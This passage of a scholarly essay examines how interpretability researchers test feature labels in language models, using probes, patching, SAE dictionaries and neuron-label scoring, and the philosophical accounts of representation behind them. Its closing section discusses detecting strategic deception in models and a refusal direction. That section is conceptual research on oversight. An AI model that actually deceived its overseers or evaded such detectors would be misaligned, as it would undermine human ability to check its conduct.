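A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because the researchers used the wrong labels. The model represents discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, whereas one for "black", "white" and "empty" never got much above 75%. A black disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next, so "black" would have been a poor label for either direction. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction was enough to change the owner of a disc, and the average number of errors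 fell from 2.723 to 0.10.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes predicted the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. This became more common towards the end. Changing the board features still changed the model's predictions in end games, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model probably has several ways of finding legal moves, so the interventions show that the board features can determine its predictions, but not that its predictions always depend on them.

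In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. This extends the result to other kinds of model, but the accuracy is evidence only that the models contain information about the board, not that they use it.

### Replacing Texas with California

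*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The test examined how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", which it might have memorised as a phrase that goes with Dallas or worked out by first identifying the state as Texas.

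*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output. It treats the graphs as hypotheses and tests them by changing the features. In one graph, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento". A blog review of the paper found this convincing and took it to show that the features are not just correlations.

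That conclusion is reasonable for this prompt. The replacement changed the answer to the one that fit both the new state and the rest of the sentence, as we would expect if later layers use these features to determine which state's capital to name. This effect was more specific than that of clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which made the model talk about the bridge. But one example does not show how often such replacements work.

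### How an intervention can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change the output exactly as expected even if the network does not normally use that direction. The patch may work by activating what they call a "dormant parallel pathway".

In an invented layer with three neurons, the first neuron is 5 for horses and −5 for cows, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0. The third is 2.4 for horses and −2.4 for cows. Later layers add the second and third neurons, and a positive total means "horse". Suppose a researcher studies the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which mixes the first two neurons. The activation's component along this direction is 3 for every horse and −3 for every cow, so a probe can separate the animals perfectly.

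| Run | Activation | Total that determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | (5, 0, 2.4) | 2.4 |
| Cow | (−5, 0, −2.4) | −2.4 |
| Horse, with the cow's amount of the direction patched in | (1.4, −4.8, 2.4) | −2.4 |
| Horse, with the direction ablated | (3.2, −2.4, 2.4) | 0 |
| Horse, with only the cow's first neuron patched in | (−5, 0, 2.4) | 2.4 |
| Horse, with only the cow's second neuron patched in | (5, 0, 2.4) | 2.4 |

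In ordinary runs, the network's answer depends entirely on the third neuron. Yet patching the direction changes the answer from "horse" to "cow", and ablating it leaves neither answer favored, which suggests that the network uses the direction. The direction covaries with the animals because of a neuron that has no effect on later layers, and it affects the answer through another neuron that stays constant in ordinary runs.

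The patch works on every horse and every cow, so a high success rate would not expose the problem. The low error rates in the Othello experiments do not by themselves rule it out either. Patching the first two neurons separately does expose it here, because neither patch changes the answer alone. In a real model with superposition, single neurons are poor units, so it is much harder to know how to divide a direction into parts. Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need further evidence before saying that a direction is the one the model uses, not that patching directions is useless.

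The opposite mistake is also possible. An ablation may leave the output unchanged because another part of the network does the same job, so a feature that the network normally uses can appear irrelevant.

### The misfire test

An experiment on use can show what a feature does without showing that the feature is ever wrong, and measuring information doesn't show this either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal vision with one who wears prism glasses that flip the image and who, at least at first, reaches to the left for things on the right. It is natural to say that the second person's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about where things are, though only the first person's reaching suits that information.

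A decisive test of a feature would therefore use an input on which the feature appears to misfire, and check whether the model's behaviour follows the feature or the input. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of the state containing Arrowhead Stadium, which is in Kansas City, Missouri. If the model's "Kansas" feature becomes active and the model answers "Topeka", the capital of Kansas, then its answer follows the feature.

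For Harding, the next step is to correct the feature by replacing "Kansas" with "Missouri" in the activation, changing as little else as possible, and then to run the same question again. If the model now answers "Jefferson City", the activation had misrepresented which state the stadium is in. Under Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents a property of an input if and only if correcting its information about that property improves the output in the expected way. In her BERT example, the activation misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb if changing it to mark the word as a noun makes the model assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

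The result would also bear on the disjunction problem. Suppose the model names the governor of Kansas when asked who governs the stadium's state, and Kansas's neighbours when asked which states border that state. It then treats the stadium as being in Kansas. The broader label "Kansas or Kansas City" would not explain these answers, even if a record of activations favoured it.

Suppose instead that the "Kansas" feature is active but the model follows the input and answers "Jefferson City". This result is harder to interpret. The feature might not affect this answer, or its label might be too narrow. Or the feature might have misfired and later layers corrected it, as the next layer of Othello-GPT restored a disc that the researchers had changed.

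The Othello and Texas experiments both resemble this test, because each put a feature at odds with the input and the output followed the feature. But the researchers created the mismatch themselves. Switching on a "California" feature during a question about Dallas, for example, shows how later layers would respond to a misfire. Natural mistakes would be easy to find in Othello, because Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. A researcher could check whether those moves would have been legal on the board that the probes recovered, and whether correcting that board led to legal moves. A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that takes a natural misfire through all these steps, though a longer search might find one.

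### What makes the misfire an error?

Even if such a test succeeded, we would still need a standard that makes "Missouri" the correct state for the feature to indicate. Harding gets this standard from the task, which she specifies as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, partly to avoid the dispute about whether language models can represent the world at all. Whether "Missouri" is correct therefore depends on the chosen task. If the task is to answer questions correctly, "Topeka" is a bad answer and correcting the feature helps. But "Topeka" might be the best answer if the task is to predict what a careless sports fan would write, and correcting the feature would then do harm.

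*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds the requirement that misrepresentation be a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely a mismatch that an outside observer notices. A function that came from training might meet this condition. One that depends on how people use the chatbot would be less independent of outsiders, though it would lead to the same verdict in the stadium case.

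The two standards can also disagree, as they do for the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Given a husky in snow, its main feature is active and it answers "wolf". If the task is to tell the animals apart, correcting the information about wolves improves the answer, so by Harding's test the feature misrepresents the husky as a wolf. But the classifier's training history supports the label "snow", which fits the picture. The experiment would have the same result under either standard, so it cannot settle which one to use. Harding accepts that when two properties are closely correlated in the training data, it may be indeterminate which one an activation represents.

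*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects both the misrepresentation requirement and the reliance on a task. It argues that defining representation relative to a task makes explanations less general, and that a representation can be mostly inaccurate yet still support robust success. The vervets' eagle call would be a good example. This is a fair objection to expecting every misrepresentation to worsen the output. But under the content claim, some activations can be errors, so anyone who drops Harding's test needs another way to identify them.

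### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi and colleagues classify interpretability experiments using computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Associational evidence shows a statistical link in observed data. Interventional evidence shows the effect of changing something. Counterfactual evidence concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different.

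Their example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusals, they say, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activation makes refusals more common, the researcher may conclude that the activation affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that it is the mechanism of refusal. A counterfactual question would be what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying. The same distinctions apply to labels.

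| Evidence | Question about the feature labelled "Kansas" | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is it active more often when a passage concerns Kansas? | Covariation |
| Intervention | Does replacing it with "Missouri" change which capital the model names? | Use, on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have answered this question about the stadium correctly if the feature had been right? | Part of the content claim |

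Finding more passages that activate the feature would strengthen the evidence for covariation, but no number of them would show that later layers use the feature. Joshi and colleagues add that determining precisely what a feature means takes counterfactual evidence, and that even interventions are not enough.

Counterfactual evidence is hard to get because someone has to specify what stays the same in the imagined case. This is easier for a network than for most things scientists study, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt on the same weights with a single change. It is still hard to make a change that affects only the feature's information about the state, which is the problem Harding's probes for other properties are meant to solve. Counterfactual evidence also concerns what the model would have answered, not which answer was correct, so the content claim still needs a separate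 standard of correctness.

Researchers often word their findings more strongly than this scheme allows. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to say more than the evidence supported. For instance, some researchers used verbs such as "encodes" to report the results of probes or patching. Joshi and colleagues call these mismatches potential gaps, since such a verb may be only a habit of the field, and they attribute the problem to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable experiments.

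## Does a feature have one right label?

A researcher with no evidence about how the model uses a feature or what the feature represents can still defend its label as a claim about covariation. Many published labels do badly even as covariation claims. Others do well, but a different label, or a different way of dividing the model's activations into features, often does about as well.

### Scoring a label by simulation

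Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the most widely used automatic test of a label. Once GPT-4 had labelled a neuron, they gave it only the label and some text, and it guessed how active the neuron would be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations:

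$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \,\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $s_i$ is the guess, and the bars mark averages. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "the bridge and tunnel" are 0, 8, 0 and 4. Given the label "bridges", GPT-4 guesses 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 50/√(44 × 75), or about 0.87, so the label scores high even though it leaves out tunnels.

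When OpenAI announced the work, it reported that the vast majority of its labels for 307,200 neurons scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar text, because it describes only a correlation. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the same label would score equally well in both cases.

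### Looking for a label's mistakes

A label can also score well despite being plainly wrong about when a neuron is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, pointed out that each score came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. They imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

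They therefore looked for mistakes in a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

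Huang and colleagues also tested the use claim. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If neurons with labels about places help it do this, then replacing their activations with those from a prompt about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. On most tasks, changing the neurons with the best-scoring labels worked about as well as changing neurons picked at random. Only labels about numbers did somewhat better. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts had much larger effects. The network therefore does use some neurons that covary with these words, but the labels mostly failed to identify them. Changing a single neuron was not enough on any task, which is a problem with neurons as units more than with the labels.

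The wording of a label can make it hard to test. GPT-4 labeled one neuron "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". If the neuron doesn't activate on Paris, it is unclear whether the label is wrong. More than 30% of the labels contain "related to", which also makes them hard to test. Vague wording makes a label easier to defend but less informative about the neuron.

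Labels for SAE latents can go wrong in similar ways. In an informal experiment in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 latents from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by two methods. It based one set of labels on the five passages that activated each latent most strongly, and the other on verbal descriptions that a separate network had produced from Gemma's activations on those passages. Another model then used each label to pick out, from a mixed set of 20 passages, the ones that activated the latent. It did little better than chance with either kind of label. The test was hard because it used the sixth to fifteenth strongest passages, which can differ a good deal from the top five. One latent's three strongest passages were about selling on the website Redbubble, but its eighth was about an Indian bandit. Forty latents are too few to judge SAE labels in general, but the result shows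 how much a label can depend on how many of the top passages the labeller reads.

No labelling method is clearly the best, partly because researchers measure success in different ways. Feldhus and Kopf list more than a dozen measures, from simulated activations to human ratings, and a score on one is a poor predictor of a score on another. They also point out that a high simulation score might reflect the simulating model's skill at guessing patterns as much as the quality of the label.

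### A different corpus, a different label

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on the text researchers run through the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and written a confident label.

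To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 4 (14%) |

Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each.

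A covariation claim can still hold if it specifies the kind of text it covers. Neuron 221's activation may well covary with song titles on Quora and with dates on Wikipedia. It is harder to defend either label as what the neuron represents. The result for random directions is more troubling, because their top sentences looked just as meaningful even though neither training nor a researcher had selected those directions. A clear theme among a feature's top passages is therefore weak evidence that the feature is special.

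### Good scores from random parts

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to whole networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers. The language model Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent.

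In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran trained models on random numbers instead of the usual embeddings, drawing new numbers each time a word appeared. The labels from this control scored near chance, so the test can detect some failures.

The random networks' latents were simpler, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

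$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top passages. A latent that responds to one token has an $H$ of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an $H$ of 3. In the trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed low, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

The good scores are less surprising if each token enters a network with its own list of numbers, because random layers can scramble the list and still leave it recognisable. A latent that picks out "bridge" in such a network can correctly be labelled "the word 'bridge'" if the label claims only covariation. But if the weights are entirely random, training did not select the pattern, so it has no function and cannot misrepresent anything, according to theories that tie content to training. A high label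 score therefore cannot by itself be evidence that a feature has content.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction started at random, and training could turn it by at most about 37 degrees. That is a tight limit in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are usually almost at right angles. Labels for the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on their test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The restricted SAEs also did about as well at making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones. So even an intervention that works as intended may not show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

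### Chance discoveries

A large dictionary makes it easy to find a latent that seems to fit almost any label. Suppose a researcher tests each latent for a link to whether a film review is positive, and the test wrongly reports a link for 1% of unrelated latents. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the test would report more than 300 links even if none existed.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such errors. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has roughly the same correlations with the other latents, but a program generates it without using the reviews' ratings. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the real latents and the knockoffs together, and compared the weight $\beta_j$ that it gave to each latent with the weight $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that it gave to the knockoff:

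$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a latent has no link to the ratings, its knockoff is as likely as the latent to get the larger weight. The number of strongly negative values of $W$ therefore shows roughly how many strongly positive ones to expect by chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1.$$

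Of the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, 129 passed. At most 11 can have been equally far below zero, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over the 0.1 limit.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that about three quarters of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations is too strong. There is no reason to expect a latent for place names to track whether a review is positive, so it would fail this test however good its own label was. The 10% limit also assumes that the activations roughly follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when many of them are exactly zero. But anyone who searches thousands of latents for one that matches a chosen label needs some correction of this kind.

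### What the dictionary adds

Researchers decide how many latents a dictionary has, and the available labels depend on that choice. A small dictionary might have one latent for horses, while a larger one has separate latents for racehorses, foals and horses in paintings. Researchers call this feature splitting. Both dictionaries may describe the same activations accurately, so the label "horse" and the three narrower labels may all be correct.

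In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow latent activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. Suppose a model marks words that begin with S with (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "snake", so "sofa" gives (1, 0) and "snake" gives (1, 1). Either of two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly.

| Directions of the two latents | Their activity on "sofa" | Their activity on "snake" | Sparsity term for "snake" |
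|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower sparsity term, so training favours it. Its first latent is active on "sofa" and other words that begin with S, but not on "snake". The model does represent the first letter of "snake", but the SAE has moved that information into the "snake" latent. A researcher might instead conclude that the label "begins with S" is wrong, or that the model doesn't represent the letter.

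The number of latents that may be active at once has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned all 50 features correctly. When the average was only 5, the SAE's latents mixed features that often occurred together. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the 50 correct features under the same limit, so training favored the wrong dictionary. The latents also included negative amounts of features that rarely occurred together, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

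An SAE can have the correct number of active latents and still miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs, each set to the correct number, on artificial data with 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

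Dictionaries also differ between training runs that start from different random weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They then trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M with the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as recurring if both other SAEs had a latent pointing in a similar direction. About 64% of latents recurred when 64 were active per token, about 56% when 128 were active, and only about 3% when 256 were active. In the first two cases, the matching latents were mostly active on the same tokens.

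A label is easier to defend if its latent appears in several runs, because it is probably not an accident of the starting weights. But a recurring latent can still be wrong, since having too few active latents can push every run to mix the same features. A latent that appears only once may also be genuine, because a dictionary of limited size might pick up different real patterns each time.

### Kinetic, potential or total energy?

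Even a perfect method for finding features might leave a choice between labels that fit equally well. The philosopher Sara Pernille Jensen argued this in an abstract for TU Dortmund University's 2025 workshop *Machine Learning meets Scientific Understanding*. One of her examples is the total energy of a physical system, which is the sum of its kinetic and potential energy, so any two of these quantities determine the third.

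Jensen sees no difficulty if each neuron depends on a single quantity. But suppose a layer has two neurons and spreads the information over both of them. Let $K$ be the kinetic energy, $P$ the potential energy and $T$ the total. The layer's activation is

$$\mathbf{h} = K\,(1, 2) + P\,(2, 1).$$

Because $P = T - K$, we can rewrite this in terms of total energy and either kinetic or potential energy.

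| Quantities the layer might represent | The activation as a sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic and potential energy | 2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (2, 1) | (8, 7) |
| Kinetic and total energy | 2 × (−1, 1) + 5 × (2, 1) | (8, 7) |
| Potential and total energy | 3 × (1, −1) + 5 × (1, 2) | (8, 7) |

The three descriptions agree for all values of the energies. A linear probe can't distinguish between them, because it can recover all the quantities. The total, for example, is one third of the sum of the two neurons' activations.

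Intervening on the activation doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions either. On the first, adding (1, 2) raises the kinetic energy by 1 and leaves the potential energy unchanged. On the second, it raises both the kinetic and the total energy by 1. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same output. This makes the choice harder than the one between "horse" and "horse or cow at night", because those labels differ on some pictures.

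Jensen contrasts this with a written equation, whose symbols show which quantities a physicist chose to represent. A network's activations carry the information without showing such a choice. She accepts Harding's three requirements for representation but thinks the problem remains even when a network meets them.

In some networks, the way later layers use the two neurons could help show which label is better. If those layers only ever add the two neurons together, they respond only to the total energy, so "total energy" is the better label. If they combine the two dimensions in many ways, this evidence doesn't settle the choice. Exceptions to a law could also help. Jensen's other examples include the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Real gases depart from it at high pressure, so a researcher could check whether a direction labelled "temperature" follows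 the actual temperature or the value that the law predicts. No such test exists for the energies if "total energy" means the sum of the other two.

One could accept all three descriptions, much as Bergman accepts several contents for a frog's signal. The layer would then represent the state of the system's energy, and each pair of labels would be one way of describing it. That seems reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that the network has one pair of concepts for researchers to discover. Jensen therefore recommends caution with words such as "concept" and "representation".

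### What counts as a single meaning?

Interpretability researchers often aim for monosemantic features, which means features with a single meaning. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026), they use at least five criteria to decide whether a feature qualifies:

- It is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description captures its behaviour.
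- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Researchers cannot split it into smaller components.

A feature can pass some of these criteria and fail others. BERT's random directions did well on the first, at least within one collection of text. A latent that responds to a single token in an untrained network may pass the first three. The paper argues that some criteria provide evidence of a single meaning without establishing it, and that others describe what makes a feature easy for people to understand. It treats only two as part of what it means for a feature to have a single meaning. The feature must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

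The second requirement handles feature splitting well. Dividing "horse" into racehorses and foals may not help a researcher explain how a model tells horses from cows, but it may be essential to explaining how the model answers questions about betting. Whether a feature has one meaning then depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. The alternative is that one dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and nobody has given a good reason to think so.

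The two requirements are less help in choosing the label. Kinetic, potential and total energy are each a single variable, so the first requirement gives no reason to choose one pair over another. A variable in the model's computation also has no built-in name, so researchers might agree that a feature is one variable, that later layers use it and that dividing it would explain nothing more, and still disagree over whether to call it "horse" or "looks like a horse".

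### Properties without a name

A feature may also track something for which the labeller has no word. OpenAI raised this possibility for its neurons, and the philosopher Florian Boge developed a version of it in a 2024 paper on neural networks in science. His concern is that a network may succeed because it has picked up a real and relevant property that scientists have not noticed. He called this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. The name reverses the worry researchers often have, that a network is like Clever Hans and succeeds by using an irrelevant cue.

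Label tests are badly suited to finding such a feature. A network that sorts photographs of fruit might have a feature for a subtle mixture of colour and shine that shows which fruit will soon bruise. A labeller who doesn't know about this property might write "shiny apples and some pears". That label would score poorly, but so would a careless label for an ordinary feature, or any short label for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. A low score alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

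Researchers could invent a word, such as "glimmer", for whatever the feature responds to. If that is all "glimmer" means, the feature can never be wrong about it, because anything that activates the feature has glimmer by definition. The label would fit perfectly, but it would not support the claim that the feature has content. If someone then stored the fruit for a week and found that most of the pieces that activated the feature had bruised, "glimmer" could instead mean the property that leads to bruising. A piece that activated the feature but lacked this property would be a candidate for an error.

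## Could a label be only a useful way of speaking?

How finely to divide a feature such as "horse" may depend on what a researcher wants to explain. Some philosophers think that what an internal state represents also depends partly on what the person describing it wants to explain or predict. If they are right, whether a label ascribes meaning or only covariation is partly up to the labeller.

### Egan's gloss

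The philosopher Frances Egan defends a view of this kind about theories of how minds compute. One of her examples is David Marr's 1982 account of early vision, in which the visual system transforms the light reaching the eye roughly like this:

$$F(x, y) = \nabla^2 G * I(x, y)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at each point, $G\,*$ blurs the image slightly, and $\nabla^2$ measures how quickly the slope of the brightness changes. The result crosses zero wherever brightness changes abruptly, as it often does at the edge of an object.

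For Egan, the theory proper covers which mathematical function the mechanism computes, how it computes it, and what the creature's surroundings are normally like. These facts are enough to explain how the mechanism helps the creature see. The statement that a cell represents an edge is only a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to understand. If the same mechanism took its input from an ear, it would compute the same function, but scientists would give it a different gloss.

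A label that is only a gloss can still be good or bad. A cell's activity covaries with many things, including patterns of light and the edges of objects, and a scientist picks the one that suits the explanation. So the rival accounts of the frog's signal need not conflict, as on Bergman's view.

On Egan's account, the theory proper for the Golden Gate Bridge feature would include the formula for its activity, its effects on later layers and the facts about text that make those effects useful. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a gloss on these. But the account fits a language model less well than it fits Marr's theory. Marr's function is simple enough to understand, and he could say why computing it helps. A model's weights also specify a function exactly, but it is too complex for anyone to understand, so explanations often have to rely on the label where Marr could rely on the theory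 proper.

### The intentional stance

We could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will do what makes sense. Daniel Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

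In one of Dennett's examples, a programmer says that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description is true and useful to an opponent, yet no line of the program encodes it. The tendency results from many parts working together. So a network could have a belief, by Dennett's standard, without having any feature that could correctly be labeled with that belief. Dennett did allow us to treat parts of a system as simpler agents, but then a part's label must also be justified by how well it predicts what that part does.

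Dennett also imagined a drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. Its owner moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight. In the United States, it would have been a mistake for the machine to enter that state in response to a quarter-balboa. In Panama, the owner wants quarter-balboas, so the mistake is now to accept an American quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that evolution does for animals and people what the owner does for the machine, and that even in their case there is no deeper fact about what a state really means.

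### The realist's reply

Realists about content, such as Fodor and Shea, hold that a state's content is a fact about the system, regardless of who describes it. They argue that content could not otherwise explain why the system succeeds or fails. A misprinted map explains why a traveller got lost only if the map was already wrong before anyone offered that explanation. Likewise, if a chatbot answers "Topeka" because its "Kansas" feature misrepresented where a stadium is, the feature must have misrepresented the location whether or not a researcher looked.

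Another objection is that interpreters' own thoughts have content, so a theory that derives all content from interpretation must also explain the content of those thoughts. As with deployment functions, a theory that covers only AI systems can leave that explanation to a separate theory.

A pragmatist can answer that the describer does not make up the facts. Dennett insisted that the patterns behind good predictions are real, and that someone who fails to notice them will predict worse. But two people can describe the same pattern differently, one simply and with many exceptions, the other in a more complicated way and with few. Dennett saw no further fact that would make one of them right. Egan can answer that the function a mechanism computes, together with its surroundings, already explains why it succeeds or fails. On her view, we say "misrepresents" of the failures that matter to us.

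The view that a label is only a useful way of speaking is convincing for prediction. It is less convincing when two labels fit a feature's past behaviour equally well and somebody has to act on one of them. A pragmatist and any sensible realist would both then look for a situation in which the labels lead to different predictions. They disagree about whether one label could still be the correct one if no such situation exists.

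| View | The label is mistaken if | An activation is mistaken if |
|---|---|---|
| Egan | It rests on a wrong account of what the mechanism computes, or doesn't help explain the ability in question | It fails by the standard of a gloss that suits the explanation |
| Dennett | A rival that is about as simple predicts clearly better | The most useful interpretation treats it as an error |
| Realist | The feature's content is something else, even if the label predicts perfectly | The condition it represents does not hold, whatever anyone says about it |

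### Text about deception

Readers understand that a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" represents the bridge, but when a label names a mental state, such as "deception" or "anger", they can easily take it to mean that the model is in that state. Representing deception is different from engaging in it, as with the "treacherous turns" latent. A feature can deserve the label "deception" because it is active when the model summarises a spy novel, explains phishing or declines to help someone lie, even though the model deceives nobody in these cases.

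*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why it is hard to link a model's internal features to a state of deceiving. It distinguishes algorithmic descriptions, which say how a system works, from intentional ones, which attribute beliefs, desires and plans. The post treats a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as algorithmic and strategic deception as intentional. The simplest link between the two would be a single internal variable for each intentional state. The "refusal direction", which researchers found can trigger a model's refusals, may be one such variable.

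Other links are just as possible. Deceiving might consist of several simpler states, each with its own variable, or the network might have several overlapping mechanisms for it. The network might also have no variable for deceiving at all. The post illustrates this with an example from *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a chess machine that searches through future moves. The machine knows that one move is better than another only because of the whole search, and no single fact about the algorithm contains that knowledge. In that case, looking for a deception variable might be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and asks where the university is.

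The post also says that a model that always calls the sky green because someone trained it to is not strategically deceptive. A strategic deceiver's behaviour would vary with the situation, with what it takes others to believe and with how it expects them to respond. The post therefore proposes studying the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as modelling oneself, modelling the user and pursuing long-term goals. This is sensible, though having all these abilities would show only that a model could deceive. The post also acknowledges that some of them may have no variable of their own either.

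The usual philosophical definitions also refer to beliefs and intentions. As Williams and colleagues explain, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can involve false statements that aren't lies. If we dropped the requirement of beliefs and intentions and counted any model that persistently misleads its users as deceptive, we would no longer need to look inside a model to tell whether it is deceptive, since its outputs and their effects on users would settle the matter.

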